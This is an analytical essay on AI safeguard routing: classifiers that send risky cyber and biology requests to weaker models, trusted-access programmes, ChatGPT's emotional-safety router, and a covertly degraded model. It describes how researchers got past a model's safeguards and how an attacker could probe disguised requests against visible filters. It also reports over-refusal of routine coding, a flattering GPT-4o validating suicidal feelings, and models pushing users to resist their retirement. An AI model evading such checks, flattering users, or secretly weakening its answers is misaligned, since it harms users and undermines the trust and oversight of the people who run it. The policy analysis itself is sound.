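| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing (authorised trial attacks), writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models would miss | Block until Anthropic can better identify legitimate users |
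| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
| Benign | Secure coding, debugging, log analysis, taking malware apart to study it | Allow; any block is probably an error |

Anthropic analyses patterns of misuse afterwards, so it may still notice a request that the classifiers allowed. This monitoring is an additional safeguard rather than a separate category.

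Anthropic prohibits work that helps attackers far more than defenders, even though some of it has legitimate uses. It acknowledges that defenders regularly practise evading detection and copying data out of a network. In the high-risk category, the same work can be legitimate or criminal depending on who is doing it and with whose permission, and the text of a request often doesn't reveal this.

The rule on finding flaws is unusual because it depends on what other companies' models can do. Fable 5 should help find flaws that many models could find, but not those that only it could find. When many models could find a flaw, defenders gain more from fixing it than attackers gain from hearing about it. A classifier will struggle to apply this rule, because how hard a flaw is to find may not be clear until some model has found it. Anthropic's wide margin is an understandable response, though it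 means defenders lose some help they could safely have had.

### How likely harm has to be

Simple arithmetic shows why a developer might accept so many false alarms. Let p be the probability that a request is harmful, given the information available to the classifier. Let M be the extra harm from using the strong model instead of the fallback if the request is harmful. Let B be the loss from downgrading the request if it is harmless, such as a worse answer or wasted time.

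Falling back prevents harm of p × M on average, and costs (1 − p) × B on average. It is worthwhile when

p × M > (1 − p) × B.

Solving for p gives

p > B / (M + B).

With M = 10,000 and B = 1, the threshold is 1/10,001, or about 0.01%. The service should send any riskier request to the weaker model, even though requests just above the threshold are nearly 10,000 times as likely to be harmless as harmful. If M were 100, the threshold would be about 1%, and if M equalled B, it would be 50%.

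An M of 10,000 doesn't require a single answer to cause a catastrophe. An attack takes many steps, and one answer usually changes the odds of success only slightly. But if a disaster would do a billion units of harm and one answer raised its probability by 1 in 100,000, M would be 10,000.

In the earlier example, 10 of 10,000 biology questions are dangerous. Each question therefore has a 0.1% chance of being dangerous, ten times the threshold, so under the rule a service with no classifier should send every biology question to the fallback. Anthropic did something close to this at launch. The classifier in the example catches 9 of the dangerous questions and flags 5% of the harmless ones. That leaves 1 dangerous question among roughly 9,500 unflagged ones, or slightly more than 0.01%, so even these are borderline. To let more biology questions through without extra risk, a developer needs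 a classifier that better separates dangerous questions from harmless ones, which Anthropic says it tried to build in August.

Nobody knows the true values of M and B, and they have no common unit. The calculation also assumes that the fallback stops the attacker. In SC Media's *‘Mythos-level’ Fable model released to public*, Etay Maor of the security company Cato Networks calls such safeguards "speed bumps rather than barricades", because the capability is still in the underlying model. If half of the attackers who meet the fallback eventually get the strong model's help, M falls to 5,000 and the threshold doubles to about 0.02%.

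A classifier also offers no protection if someone steals the model itself. Anthropic concedes that a determined, well-resourced state could have a significant chance of accessing Mythos 5's unprotected biology capabilities, for example by stealing the weights.

### What a better fallback changes

The formula also shows the advantage of a fallback over a refusal. Suppose Fable 5's answer to a legitimate question is worth 5 units to the user and the fallback's answer is worth 4. The user loses 5 units if the service refuses but only 1 if it falls back. If the fallback is useless to an attacker, M is 10,000 in both cases. The threshold is about 0.05% for refusing and 0.01% for falling back, so a service with a fallback can reasonably flag requests that are five times less likely to be harmful. This supports Anthropic's claim that a fallback softens the effect of cautious classifiers, but it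 also gives the company a reason to flag more requests.

A more capable fallback lowers B because harmless users lose less when they are switched to it. It usually lowers M too, because the fallback also gives attackers better help, so the strong model adds less harm. Both numbers probably fell when Anthropic moved biology requests from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5. If both halve, the threshold stays at about 0.01% and each false alarm does half as much harm. If B halves while M drops from 10,000 to 2,000, the threshold rises to about 0.025%, and the service should flag fewer requests.

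This second fall in M is no improvement, because the fallback has become more dangerous while the strong model is as dangerous as before. The ideal fallback would be nearly as good as the strong model at legitimate work and much worse at causing harm.

For hacking, Opus 4.8 comes fairly close to that ideal. With all safeguards off, Anthropic compared it with Mythos 5, which has the same weights as Fable 5. On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce known flaws from a general description, Mythos 5 succeeded on 83.8% of tasks and Opus 4.8 on 78.1%. On a test of turning flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits, Mythos 5 succeeded in 88.4% of trials and Opus 4.8 in 8.8%. Opus 4.8 often gained partial control of the program but rarely finished the exploit.

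Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) stated that Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning capabilities to complete the high-risk requests it receives. The Firefox result of 8.8%, about one trial in eleven, suggests that this is mostly true but overstated. An attacker who can make many attempts may need only one success. Opus 4.8 therefore has its own safeguards, and the safety of the fallback depends on them.

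The gap has persisted in newer models. In September, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 substantially outperformed Opus 5 on almost all of its cybersecurity tests, including the Firefox one.

### What attackers can get elsewhere

So far, M has been the harm that the strong model adds over its fallback. But an attacker can also use other companies' models, so M should be the harm it adds over the best help the attacker could get anywhere. If another available model would help the attacker equally well, M is zero and the formula's threshold rises to 100%. Falling back would then inconvenience harmless users without protecting anyone.

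Anthropic checked this after Amazon researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards and had it identify several software flaws. Anthropic found that less capable models, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. Fable 5 had also written code that exploited one of them, and every model tested could do the same, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5. M therefore seems to have been close to zero. Anthropic still trained a new classifier to block the technique, and said the classifier would flag more harmless coding and debugging requests. The formula gives little support for that decision if those flaws are the only evidence, but Anthropic was also trying to satisfy the US government.

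The tests of exploit writing support the opposite conclusion. On ExploitBench, Mythos 5 reached an average of 10.75 of 16 steps, compared with 5.56 for Opus 4.8 and 4.44 for GPT-5.5. The UK government's AI Security Institute also found that Mythos 5 did better on expert-level hacking tasks than GPT-5.5, the strongest fully public model it had tested. So in June, an attacker could not easily have gone to another company for help with exploits as good as Fable 5's.

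M also changes over time. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A model that could find it just before then would have given attackers something new and very dangerous, but finding it today adds nothing because every security scanner detects it.

Anthropic's lead may not last long either. According to SC Media, the company predicted around the time of the launch that others could release Mythos-class models with fewer protections within six to twelve months. OpenAI's Astra followed in September, with strong protections. A rival model lowers M only to the extent that attackers can use it, so Astra lowers it less than an equally capable model with weak safeguards would. Once such a model is freely available, Fable 5's cybersecurity fallback will mostly affect legitimate users.

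## The case for deciding by who is asking

A classifier that reads only the request has to treat identical requests the same way, whoever sends them. A hospital's security team and a ransomware gang might both ask Fable 5 to write an exploit for the same flaw, and both would get Opus 4.8 instead. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), which announced the company's programme for verified security workers, gives the example "find vulnerabilities in my code". The sender might plan to repair the code or attack someone who runs it.

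A better classifier can't settle this, because the text of the request doesn't contain the missing fact. The developer may be able to find it in evidence about the sender, such as an employer, a professional certificate or a history of reporting flaws responsibly. Supporters of trusted access want services to check that evidence in advance and apply fewer restrictions to people who pass.

### How good the check has to be

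Whether this is safe depends on how well the check separates attackers from everyone else. In the earlier biology example, 10 of 10,000 questions are dangerous, and the service should use the fallback whenever the probability of harm exceeds about 0.01%. Imagine that each question comes from a different person and that all of them apply for trusted access. If the developer approves 80% of the harmless applicants and 4% of the dangerous ones, the approved group contains 7,992 harmless people and, on average, 0.4 dangerous ones. The probability of harm in that group is

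0.4 / (7,992 + 0.4) ≈ 0.005%.

That probability is half the threshold, so everyone in the group can use the strong model. If the developer approves 20% of the dangerous applicants, the probability rises to 0.025%, and even approved users should get the fallback. The break-even point is approving about 8% of the dangerous applicants.

A stricter check lowers the probability that an approved person is a poisoner only if it rejects a larger share of would-be poisoners than of researchers. Rejecting half of each group leaves that probability unchanged and inconveniences thousands of people. The example also understates the risk of trusted access, because it assumes each person asks only one question. An approved attacker could ask hundreds, so wrongly approving a person can do far more harm than wrongly answering a single request.

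### OpenAI's cyber variants

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (May 2026) compares answers to the same prompt at different levels of access. The prompt asked for a program that exploits a published flaw in React Server Components, a tool for building websites. Ordinary GPT-5.5 refused and offered safer help, such as a scanner for affected versions. For an approved user, GPT-5.5 wrote the exploit and a deliberately vulnerable server to test it on.

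A second prompt asked the model to run the exploit against a live website. GPT-5.5 declined, even for the approved user. GPT-5.5-Cyber, a variant that OpenAI gave to a smaller group, built the attack and tried it on a local test server. OpenAI had trained this variant mainly to refuse less, and didn't expect it to be much more capable than GPT-5.5.

The second prompt also shows a limit of identity checks. It names a website, but neither the prompt nor a passport check on the sender would reveal who owns the site. OpenAI acknowledges that broader access requires more confidence about which systems people are targeting and whether they have authorisation, as well as who they are.

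GPT-5.5-Cyber had a predecessor, GPT-5.4-Cyber. OpenAI restricted it to verified defenders at the end of April, according to a second-hand account by the security site AppSec Santa (2026).

### Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red

OpenAI now runs Trusted Access for Cyber under the name Daybreak, with two levels of approval. Blue is for defensive work such as analysing malware and checking patches. Red adds penetration testing and writing exploits. The table is based on OpenAI's help page for the programme and leaves out some older models.

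| | Not approved, or switched off | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can apply | No application needed | Individuals and organisations | Organisations |
| GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Access |
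| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Only with a further approval |

Individuals who want Blue must be at least 18 and have a paid plan. They first secure the account with at least two sign-in methods, one of them a physical security key, which, unlike a password, a thief can't copy. They then verify their identity, register the key for Daybreak and wait for a decision. Organisations describe their security work and the account they plan to use. OpenAI weighs identity, risk, the intended use and the applicant's ability to "strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem", and buying a contract doesn't guarantee approval.

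Approval alone usually doesn't reduce the safeguards. In an organisation, an owner has to enable Daybreak for particular people or projects. The user then turns on a Codex switch that is off by default, or a developer sets a field in the API request. Some older models are exceptions. With models before GPT-6.1 Terra, for instance, a request that omits the field gets the account's highest level. The switch makes sense because security workers also write emails and ordinary code, which don't require reduced safeguards.

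Approval adds GPT-5.6 Cyber to the models a user can choose, but the user still has to select it. Turning on Daybreak Red doesn't send requests to a different model.

OpenAI said in May that it would still block some requests from approved users, such as those for stealing credentials, deploying malware or exploiting other people's systems. Approved users also have to accept a policy against cyber abuse and can't pass their access on to customers. OpenAI doesn't explain on the help page how it withdraws access after misuse, but it has given existing individual users until 1 October 2026 to meet the new security requirements or lose their access.

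### Anthropic's cyber programmes

Anthropic first gave Claude Mythos Preview to organisations it chose itself. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists the launch partners that received the model in April, including Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. In June, Anthropic added 150 more, including power, water and healthcare companies, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

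Anthropic also set up a Cyber Verification Program that security workers could apply to. According to an earlier version of its help page, the program was free, had a single level of access and at first covered only Opus and Sonnet models. On 6 October 2026, Anthropic divided it into three tiers and added Mythos models to all of them. The current help page, *Cyber Verification Program*, gives the details in the table.

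| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work allowed | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming reported flaws | Penetration testing, writing exploits and attack tools | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
| Who can apply | Individuals and organisations | Organisations | Organisations |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
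| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

Applicants for Defense Access verify their identity, describe their work and accept the terms. Organisations also attest that they use multi-factor authentication and replace their API keys at least every seven days.

Red Team Access requires proof of competence. A penetration testing firm can be considered if it has a recent credit in the public catalogue of software flaws or a recognised accreditation. A smaller firm without either needs a business registration at least a year old, two testers with professional certificates and evidence of recent work. A company's own red team, the staff who attack its systems to test them, must confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. This confirmation is better evidence than an identity check that the target is legitimate, but Anthropic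 still relies on the applicant's word for each test.

For Specialized Access, Anthropic reviews every application with the US government. Existing Glasswing members move into this tier.

As with Daybreak, there is often another step after approval. On Enterprise and API accounts, an administrator has to assign the access to a role or workspace. On individual and Team plans, access turns on automatically, and on Team plans it covers every user.

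Anthropic prohibits some activities in every tier, including extortion, denial-of-service attacks and anything that causes physical damage. It also warns approved users that classifiers may still block work their tier allows. Trusted access therefore supplements the request classifiers.

Anthropic reserves the right to narrow or withdraw access at any time, at its "sole discretion", if it sees activity that breaks its policies. Anthropic's *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), an approval email one recipient published in September, ties the relaxed safeguards to the uses described in the application. An organisation that exceeds its seat limit in a higher tier on the API loses access in every workspace until it removes the extra people. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days.

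### The biology programmes

OpenAI's biology programme, the *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, is much more selective than Daybreak Blue. It is open only to select institutions that already have a service agreement with the company. Institutions apply through their account representative, and OpenAI considers their biosafety, information security and intended use. Approved institutions get more detailed answers on dual-use subjects, but OpenAI still blocks answers associated with weapons and monitors for abuse.

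Anthropic took longer to offer biologists something similar. In August, it was still building an access programme with the US government and had just enrolled its first participants, according to its announcement for scientists. Researchers can now apply to the Life Sciences Verification Program, which offers Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with safeguards that permit more biology. The product page for the newest Mythos model, *Claude Mythos 5.2*, lists the life sciences and cyber programmes as the only ways to get it.

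Each approval covers one field. The usual biology safeguards still apply to a company in the Cyber Verification Program, which seems right, since skill at defending networks is not evidence that the company runs a safe laboratory.

### How much of the screening is automated

Anthropic uses an outside company, Persona Identities, to check identities. *Identity verification on Claude* tells people to have a government photo ID in hand and a phone that can take a live selfie. Persona keeps the images, and Anthropic can look at them when needed, for example to review an appeal. Someone who fails can retake the photo or use another document, and can contact Anthropic if they run out of attempts. The ease of retrying suggests software makes the first decision, but Anthropic doesn't say so.

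It is also unclear who reads the rest of an application. OpenAI tells applicants that "Approval is not automatic", so some people fail, but it does not say whether a person or a program decides. Anthropic mentions in-depth review for Specialized Access but gives no comparable detail for Defense Access. Neither company says on its programme page whether an AI model reads or scores applications. The answer would matter to a rejected applicant, partly because some laws give people rights against decisions made entirely by software.

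The speed of an approval is only weak evidence of whether software or a person reviewed the application. AppSec Santa's writer, a security researcher, was blocked by Claude one morning and approved that afternoon under the older, single-level programme. Either software or an attentive employee could have done that. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes manual vetting for users exempted from its classifiers for chemical and biological weapons, with staff examining an organisation's legitimacy, compliance with policy and information security. That would be much harder to do for every paying subscriber who can now apply for Defense Access.

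After approval, Anthropic uses software to flag suspicious use, and by default the programme requires that people can review the flags. Amazon's Bedrock service doesn't yet support that review, so Anthropic excludes most Bedrock customers.

Developers can also judge an account without requiring an application. For example, the "account trust signals" that Anthropic is working into its classifiers could allow a request from an account with a long, ordinary history, even if the same request with the same score would be blocked from a new account. The formula supports this, because a request with the same suspicious wording is less likely to be harmful when it comes from a group that rarely does harm. But a patient attacker can build up an ordinary history, which honest new users don't yet have.

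The evidence can also count against a person, as when OpenAI applies its extra check to every request from a suspicious account. A malware analyst who hasn't joined Daybreak could easily build up a suspicious record just by doing the job.

### Age prediction in ChatGPT

ChatGPT's age prediction screens people who haven't requested special access. A security researcher starts with restrictions and offers proof to have them lifted. An adult using ChatGPT starts without the teen restrictions, but ChatGPT may apply them based on a statistical guess, and the adult then has to offer proof to remove them.

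The signals are indirect, so a teacher who spends every evening on school algebra could look a lot like a pupil. Because most users are adults, even a fairly accurate system would mistake many of them for teenagers, much as a biology classifier flags many harmless questions. If 100 of 1,000 accounts belonged to teenagers, and the system found 80 of them but flagged 5% of the adults, it would restrict 125 accounts, 45 of which belonged to adults.

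An adult mistaken for a teenager can appeal with a selfie or identity document. This is a small nuisance for most adults, but it is harder for someone who has no accepted document and looks young, or who uses ChatGPT for private matters and doesn't want to attach their face to the account. Still, a wrongly restricted adult loses only some sensitive content and features, while a teenager mistaken for an adult may see harmful material. The case for guessing users' ages is stronger if the appeal is quick and the restrictions are mild.

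### Stolen accounts and approved attackers

Criminals who can't get approval may try to use someone else's. In its 2025 report, Anthropic listed two ways of exploiting an exemption, getting approved under false pretences and stealing an approved customer's API key. It judged both unlikely because of its vetting, its monitoring of trusted customers and its searches for leaked keys. It also paid outside firms to watch for markets in keys from exempt organisations. Anthropic made these judgements itself, when few users had exemptions. The programmes are far larger now, so there are more accounts to steal.

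The security rules have become stricter as well. Replacing keys every seven days limits how long a stolen one works, and from 15 December 2026 Anthropic will no longer allow long-lived keys in Defense Access. Red Team organisations must attest to background checks, company-controlled devices and limits on outgoing network traffic. For GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI accepts API requests only from approved internet addresses. Most of these defences would stop a thief who had only a copied password, but one who had taken over an approved employee's computer might get past them.

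Anthropic relies on organisations to attest that several of the controls are in place, though its API console checks some of them and keeps a workspace inactive until it complies. Shared access is a larger gap. When Anthropic approves a company for Defense Access, it verifies the business and the person applying, and the company can then add as many colleagues as it likes. On a Team plan, the company can't exclude individual members.

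Verification also doesn't stop a real professional with a real certificate from attacking a former employer. Against such people, the programme depends on deterrence and monitoring. Someone who has handed over a passport is easier to find than an anonymous user, which should discourage many people. Monitoring can expose others, but sometimes only after they have done damage. Anthropic by default keeps conversations with Mythos models for 30 days so that it can look for misuse, but eligible cyber customers that were already exempt from data retention can keep their exemption for now, which makes their conversations harder to investigate later. Anthropic plans to address this by running automated monitoring on data stored in the customer's own systems.

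### Who gets left out

Anthropic has become much more open to individuals. In April only chosen organisations could use a Mythos model, but by October an independent researcher with a paid plan and a passport could apply. OpenAI is less open to them. Individuals can't apply for Red, and Blue doesn't reduce refusals on Astra, so a researcher working alone gets OpenAI's best general model with its ordinary safeguards. OpenAI says it is working on reducing Astra's refusals for Blue too. Neither company lets an individual apply for the tier meant for writing exploits, although some people who find serious flaws work alone.

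The paperwork excludes others, because Anthropic takes physical photo IDs from most countries but not digital or temporary paper ones. A refugee with temporary papers or someone waiting for a replacement passport may therefore be unable to apply. Identity checks can also miss facts that later matter, as Anthropic discovered in June 2026 when it could not verify its users' nationality. People who use Claude through another company's product depend on that company too. In *Anthropic Cybersecurity Verification Program*, a support thread on the coding tool Cursor's forum, a user who wanted to apply learned that only Enterprise teams could do so, not people on individual plans.

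Organisations with valid documents can be refused as well. An October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* lists the reasons, which include laws under which a government might force an organisation to share its access. Anthropic is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. Both concerns are reasonable, but the first can exclude defenders because of national laws they cannot change.

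Trusted access does least for people who don't think of themselves as security workers. Helton (2026), in *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, describes being blocked after asking Claude about new settings for git hooks, small scripts that run automatically when a programmer saves or shares code. Few programmers would expect to need to join a verification programme for that. Anthropic says everyday secure development doesn't require one, but this is true only to the extent that its classifiers recognise everyday development.

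It is hard to judge how many people are wrongly excluded. On their programme pages, OpenAI and Anthropic describe their requirements, and Anthropic also gives target times, but neither reports how many people apply, how many it approves or how often it makes mistakes. An outsider would need those figures to work out whether the check separates attackers from defenders as well as the formula requires.

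### Companies as gatekeepers

Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argued in June that access to models had become a source of competitive advantage in security, alongside talent, data and infrastructure. Glasswing's launch partners included Cisco, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which all sell security products. Smaller rivals outside the programme had to compete with companies that could already use Mythos Preview to search for flaws. OpenAI's preference for applicants who can strengthen the wider ecosystem may also favour large vendors, since they protect more customers than small ones.

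The companies can fairly reply that someone had to get access first. Anthropic said that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system. The people who maintain such widely used software are the right ones to fix them. The advantage should also shrink as access widens. By October a small security company could apply for Defense Access and expect an answer in days, but it would need separate approval to use Claude on its customers' systems. Anthropic isn't yet accepting applications for security products that customers can prompt themselves.

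Anthropic has also suggested that an independent body, with members from government and industry, might eventually be best suited to run large security projects like Glasswing. Such a body could publish its criteria and hear appeals from applicants who suspect a commercial motive. For now, the main outside participant in Anthropic's decisions is the US government, which helps review Specialized Access. A European electricity company that wants to use Claude for the riskiest tests of its own grid therefore needs approval through a process that involves the US government.

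## The case for telling users and letting them choose

Someone who picks a model from a menu usually expects that model to write the reply. Supporters of disclosure think the company should tell the user when another model writes it and let the user decline the substitute. This view is compatible with routing, since a person can accept Anthropic's reasons for not letting Fable 5 write exploits and still object to getting an Opus answer labeled as Fable's.

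People who pay for a particular model, test it or depend on it have the most at stake. A subscriber who selects GPT-4o and gets GPT-5 hasn't received what they chose, and a researcher measuring Fable 5 needs to know that Fable 5 produced the answers. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026), a study of the protests over GPT-4o, describes users who had spent a long time learning the model's quirks and built their working methods around its answers. One called losing it without notice "a huge blow to business". A newer model can be better on average and still break a method tuned to the old one. Other users in the study treated the choice of model as a matter of principle rather than convenience.

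A user who declines a switch may prefer no answer to the substitute's, or may want the original model to answer anyway. A company can let users refuse the substitute at little risk, since an attacker who gets no answer learns only that the classifier flagged the request. But letting everyone insist on the original model would remove the safeguard.

### Emotional conversations in ChatGPT

In early September 2025, OpenAI announced that it would route conversations showing acute distress to reasoning models. It said that in its tests, these models followed safety guidelines more consistently than its fast chat models and were better at resisting manipulative prompts. OpenAI credited a training method called deliberative alignment, which teaches a model to reason through the guidelines before it answers.

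OpenAI also had to address recent harm to users. In spring 2025, an update made GPT-4o more flattering and submissive, and users found it affirming destructive emotions, including suicidal ones, according to The Decoder. OpenAI withdrew the update. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI rolls out safety routing system parental controls on ChatGPT* links the new safety features to many incidents in which ChatGPT models had validated users' delusions. OpenAI also faced a wrongful-death lawsuit over a teenage boy who died by suicide after months of conversations with ChatGPT. GPT-4o was still available to paying users because OpenAI had restored it after the GPT-5 launch.

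OpenAI began testing the router on the last weekend of September. Subscribers soon noticed that some replies didn't sound like they came from the model they had selected. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, then explained the test in a statement that the programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2025) reproduced. When a conversation touched on "sensitive and emotional topics", ChatGPT might switch to a reasoning model or to GPT-5. Routing applied to each message separately, and the switch was temporary. ChatGPT would name the active model if asked.

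Asking ChatGPT which model was answering was a poor substitute for a notice of the switch. A user had to suspect a switch before thinking to ask, and the router might send the question to a different model from the one that had just replied. The Decoder reported on a technical review by a user called Lex, who found that prompts about the model's persona or awareness also triggered a switch, so asking ChatGPT about itself could have changed which model replied.

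Turley's description was also broader than the original plan, because "sensitive and emotional topics" covers much ordinary conversation, while "acute distress" suggests a crisis. Lex's review suggested that harmless personal messages often went to a stricter model that users had identified as "gpt-5-chat-safety", and The Decoder reports signs of another model for prompts that might ask for something illegal. This is one user's investigation, and although others confirmed similar results, it can't show how often the router made a mistake.

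Paying users were especially angry. Nield reported in *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* that they couldn't turn the routing off or easily tell when it happened. One complained that the model menu was "now basically UI theater". Nield compared this to watching television with the parental controls locked on and no children in the house.

A Plus subscriber gave a more detailed account on OpenAI's forum, in *GPT model switching and lock to "restricted version of GPT‑5" without consent?*. After a long conversation with GPT-4o, ChatGPT had switched to a more restricted version of GPT-5 and stayed there whatever the subscriber selected or talked about. An invented scenario about office politics had the same effect. OpenAI's support staff attributed the switch to the safety routing test, but the subscriber suspected a bug. That is plausible, since Turley had described switches that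 lasted for single messages. A notice on each reply would have shown which explanation was right.

The best argument for overriding the user's choice is that a person in crisis may be the least likely to pick the safer model. Someone who relies on a flattering model may also resist leaving it. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a study of psychological safety in several GPT models, cites one researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to campaign against its retirement. On that view, the attachment is itself a safety problem, and the protests against retiring GPT-4o are weak evidence that the model was good for the protesters.

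But this is an argument against letting a distressed person keep GPT-4o, and OpenAI could have acted on it while still labelling each reply with the model that wrote it. A visible switch might have taught some of the users who most wanted GPT-4o to hide their distress by avoiding certain words, but neither OpenAI's announcement nor Turley's statement included that argument. Turley's offer to name the model on request also suggests that OpenAI wasn't trying to keep the switch secret.

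Attachment was also only one of the protesters' complaints. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) groups posts from the campaign to keep GPT-4o by theme, with separate categories for the model's retirement and for changes the company made through routing, safety mechanisms and other settings. A person could be resigned to losing GPT-4o and still want to know, until it was retired, whether they were talking to it.

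### The hidden safeguard in Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with a 319-page system card. The card described visible fallbacks for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation. It also stated that Anthropic would weaken Fable 5's help with building frontier language models in a way users could not see.

Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, quoted the passage, which Anthropic has since replaced. Fable 5 would still answer, but Anthropic would limit the answer's usefulness through methods such as these:

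- prompt modification, which changes the text the model receives;
- steering vectors, which push the model's internal activations in a chosen direction while it works;
- parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which changes the model's behaviour by training a small number of weights.

Some press accounts confused the hidden safeguard with the fallbacks. Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* describes Fable 5 as quietly rerouting requests to a lesser model. According to the original card, Fable 5 would not fall back to a different model in these cases, while switches to another model were visible from the start. A label naming the answering model wouldn't have exposed the safeguard, because the answer came from Fable 5.

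Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. Those organisations could have encountered it often. If nearly all of the affected traffic came from 0.1% of organisations, and they sent an average number of requests, the safeguard would have weakened about 30% of their answers. If they sent ten times the average, the share would still have been about 3%.

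The reaction began within hours. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who builds open models, made the fullest objection in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*. He found the visible cybersecurity and biology filters frustrating but consistent, and within Anthropic's rights. But he called a model that becomes less intelligent without notice "categorically misaligned AI". He asked why Anthropic hadn't used a classifier and a fallback for this subject too, and took the different treatment as a sign that the company was protecting its market position. He also argued that researchers outside the leading companies help keep AI safe, and that he could no longer trust the best model in his own field.

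*Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports objections from other critics. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology policy, thought the "secret sabotage" strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety as an excuse for monopoly. Jeremy Howard, who leads the research group Fast AI, pointed out that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same. He thought this would speed up the leader and widen the imbalance of power. Willison disliked the idea of a model silently corrupting its answers about chip design to slow down research that conflicted with Anthropic's goals.

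Anthropic gave in almost immediately, telling reporters on 10 June that it would make the safeguard visible and revising the system card the next day. Flagged requests would now fall back to Opus 4.8 with a notice, as requests flagged for cybersecurity and biology already did, and developers using the API would get a reason for each refusal. The company apologised and said, "We made the wrong tradeoff."

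The reversal removed the secrecy but left the restriction. Lambert thought this addressed a key concern but didn't fully restore trust. In *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, Willison (2026) welcomed the change but wanted Anthropic to drop this kind of refusal entirely. Howard's complaint about the imbalance of power applies almost as well to a visible fallback, since rival researchers lose Fable 5's help either way. However, a notice does let them take the question to another company's model.

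### Why a developer might hide a safeguard

Anthropic explained its original choice in a post to developers that Willison quoted. It said that people can probe a visible safeguard, so making one robust enough takes time. A hidden safeguard, by its account, can target a narrower set of requests and flag very few harmless ones.

A rival laboratory that wants help with a training system might think of 50 ways to disguise the request. If the service shows a notice whenever it flags a request, the laboratory can try each disguise once and keep the ones that produce no notice. Without notices, it has to judge the quality of each answer, and a bad answer might be an ordinary mistake. It might need 20 attempts at each disguise to be reasonably sure, or 1,000 in all, and it would need a way to grade the answers.

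To withstand such a search, a visible safeguard needs a safety margin wide enough to catch disguised requests too, and that wider margin also affects harmless users. The hidden version spares most of them. If the estimate of 0.03% was right, 9,997 of every 10,000 requests would have passed through untouched.

Suppose that, out of a million requests, a hidden safeguard would weaken the answers to 100 harmless requests, while a visible safeguard would send 1,000 harmless requests to Opus 4.8. These numbers are invented, as Anthropic hasn't published a comparison. With these numbers, the visible safeguard does less harm overall only if a secretly weakened answer harms the user more than ten times as much as an announced switch.

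Hiding a switch to a weaker model could easily do much more harm than disclosing it. A researcher who sees a notice loses a minute and gets a somewhat weaker answer from a known model. A researcher who isn't told might mistake bad advice about a training run for the best Fable 5 can give, and waste days of expensive computing time before finding the fault.

Users whose answers Anthropic never altered would also lose time. If 20,000 of the million requests concerned machine learning, and users rechecked one in 20 of those answers because they couldn't rule out sabotage, they would make 1,000 needless checks. That equals the number of false alarms from the visible safeguard, and it doesn't include any harm from the weakened answers themselves.

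Secrecy also works less well against a capable rival than against an individual researcher. A frontier laboratory could send the same tasks to Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, run the resulting code and look for subjects where Fable's usual lead disappeared. It would know from the system card what to look for. A graduate student with a single question about distributed training would be much less likely to run this comparison.

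### What evaluators and users lose

A hidden safeguard can distort an evaluation without the tester knowing. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line coding tasks, Mythos 5 scored 88.0% and Fable 5 scored 84.3%. Fable's fallbacks were visible, and Anthropic reported that 20.9% of its trials hit a safety refusal, after which Opus 4.8 finished the task. Readers can therefore tell that the safeguards probably account for much of the gap between the two products, which have the same weights. If the safeguards had been hidden, an outside tester would have seen only the lower score and might have concluded that the model was worse at the tasks.

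Safety researchers have a particular reason to want disclosure because they test whether models deliberately underperform. A model that gives weak answers because its developer altered it could look much like one that is underperforming on purpose. In Anthropic's tests, early prototypes of the hidden safeguard also caused repeated reasoning failures in the model, along with what Anthropic called apparent distress. The version it launched did not increase the signs of distress.

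Users also can't report an error they don't know about. When OpenAI began rerouting suspicious Codex traffic to GPT-5.2 in February 2026, it asked people to report mistaken switches with a feedback command, but most of its products didn't yet show when a switch had happened. In *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026), a Codex subscriber describes how the tool suddenly became slower and felt different after working normally all morning. The subscriber turned on detailed logging and found GPT-5.2 listed in the logs. A less technical or less suspicious user would not have found this evidence, and so could not have reported the switch.

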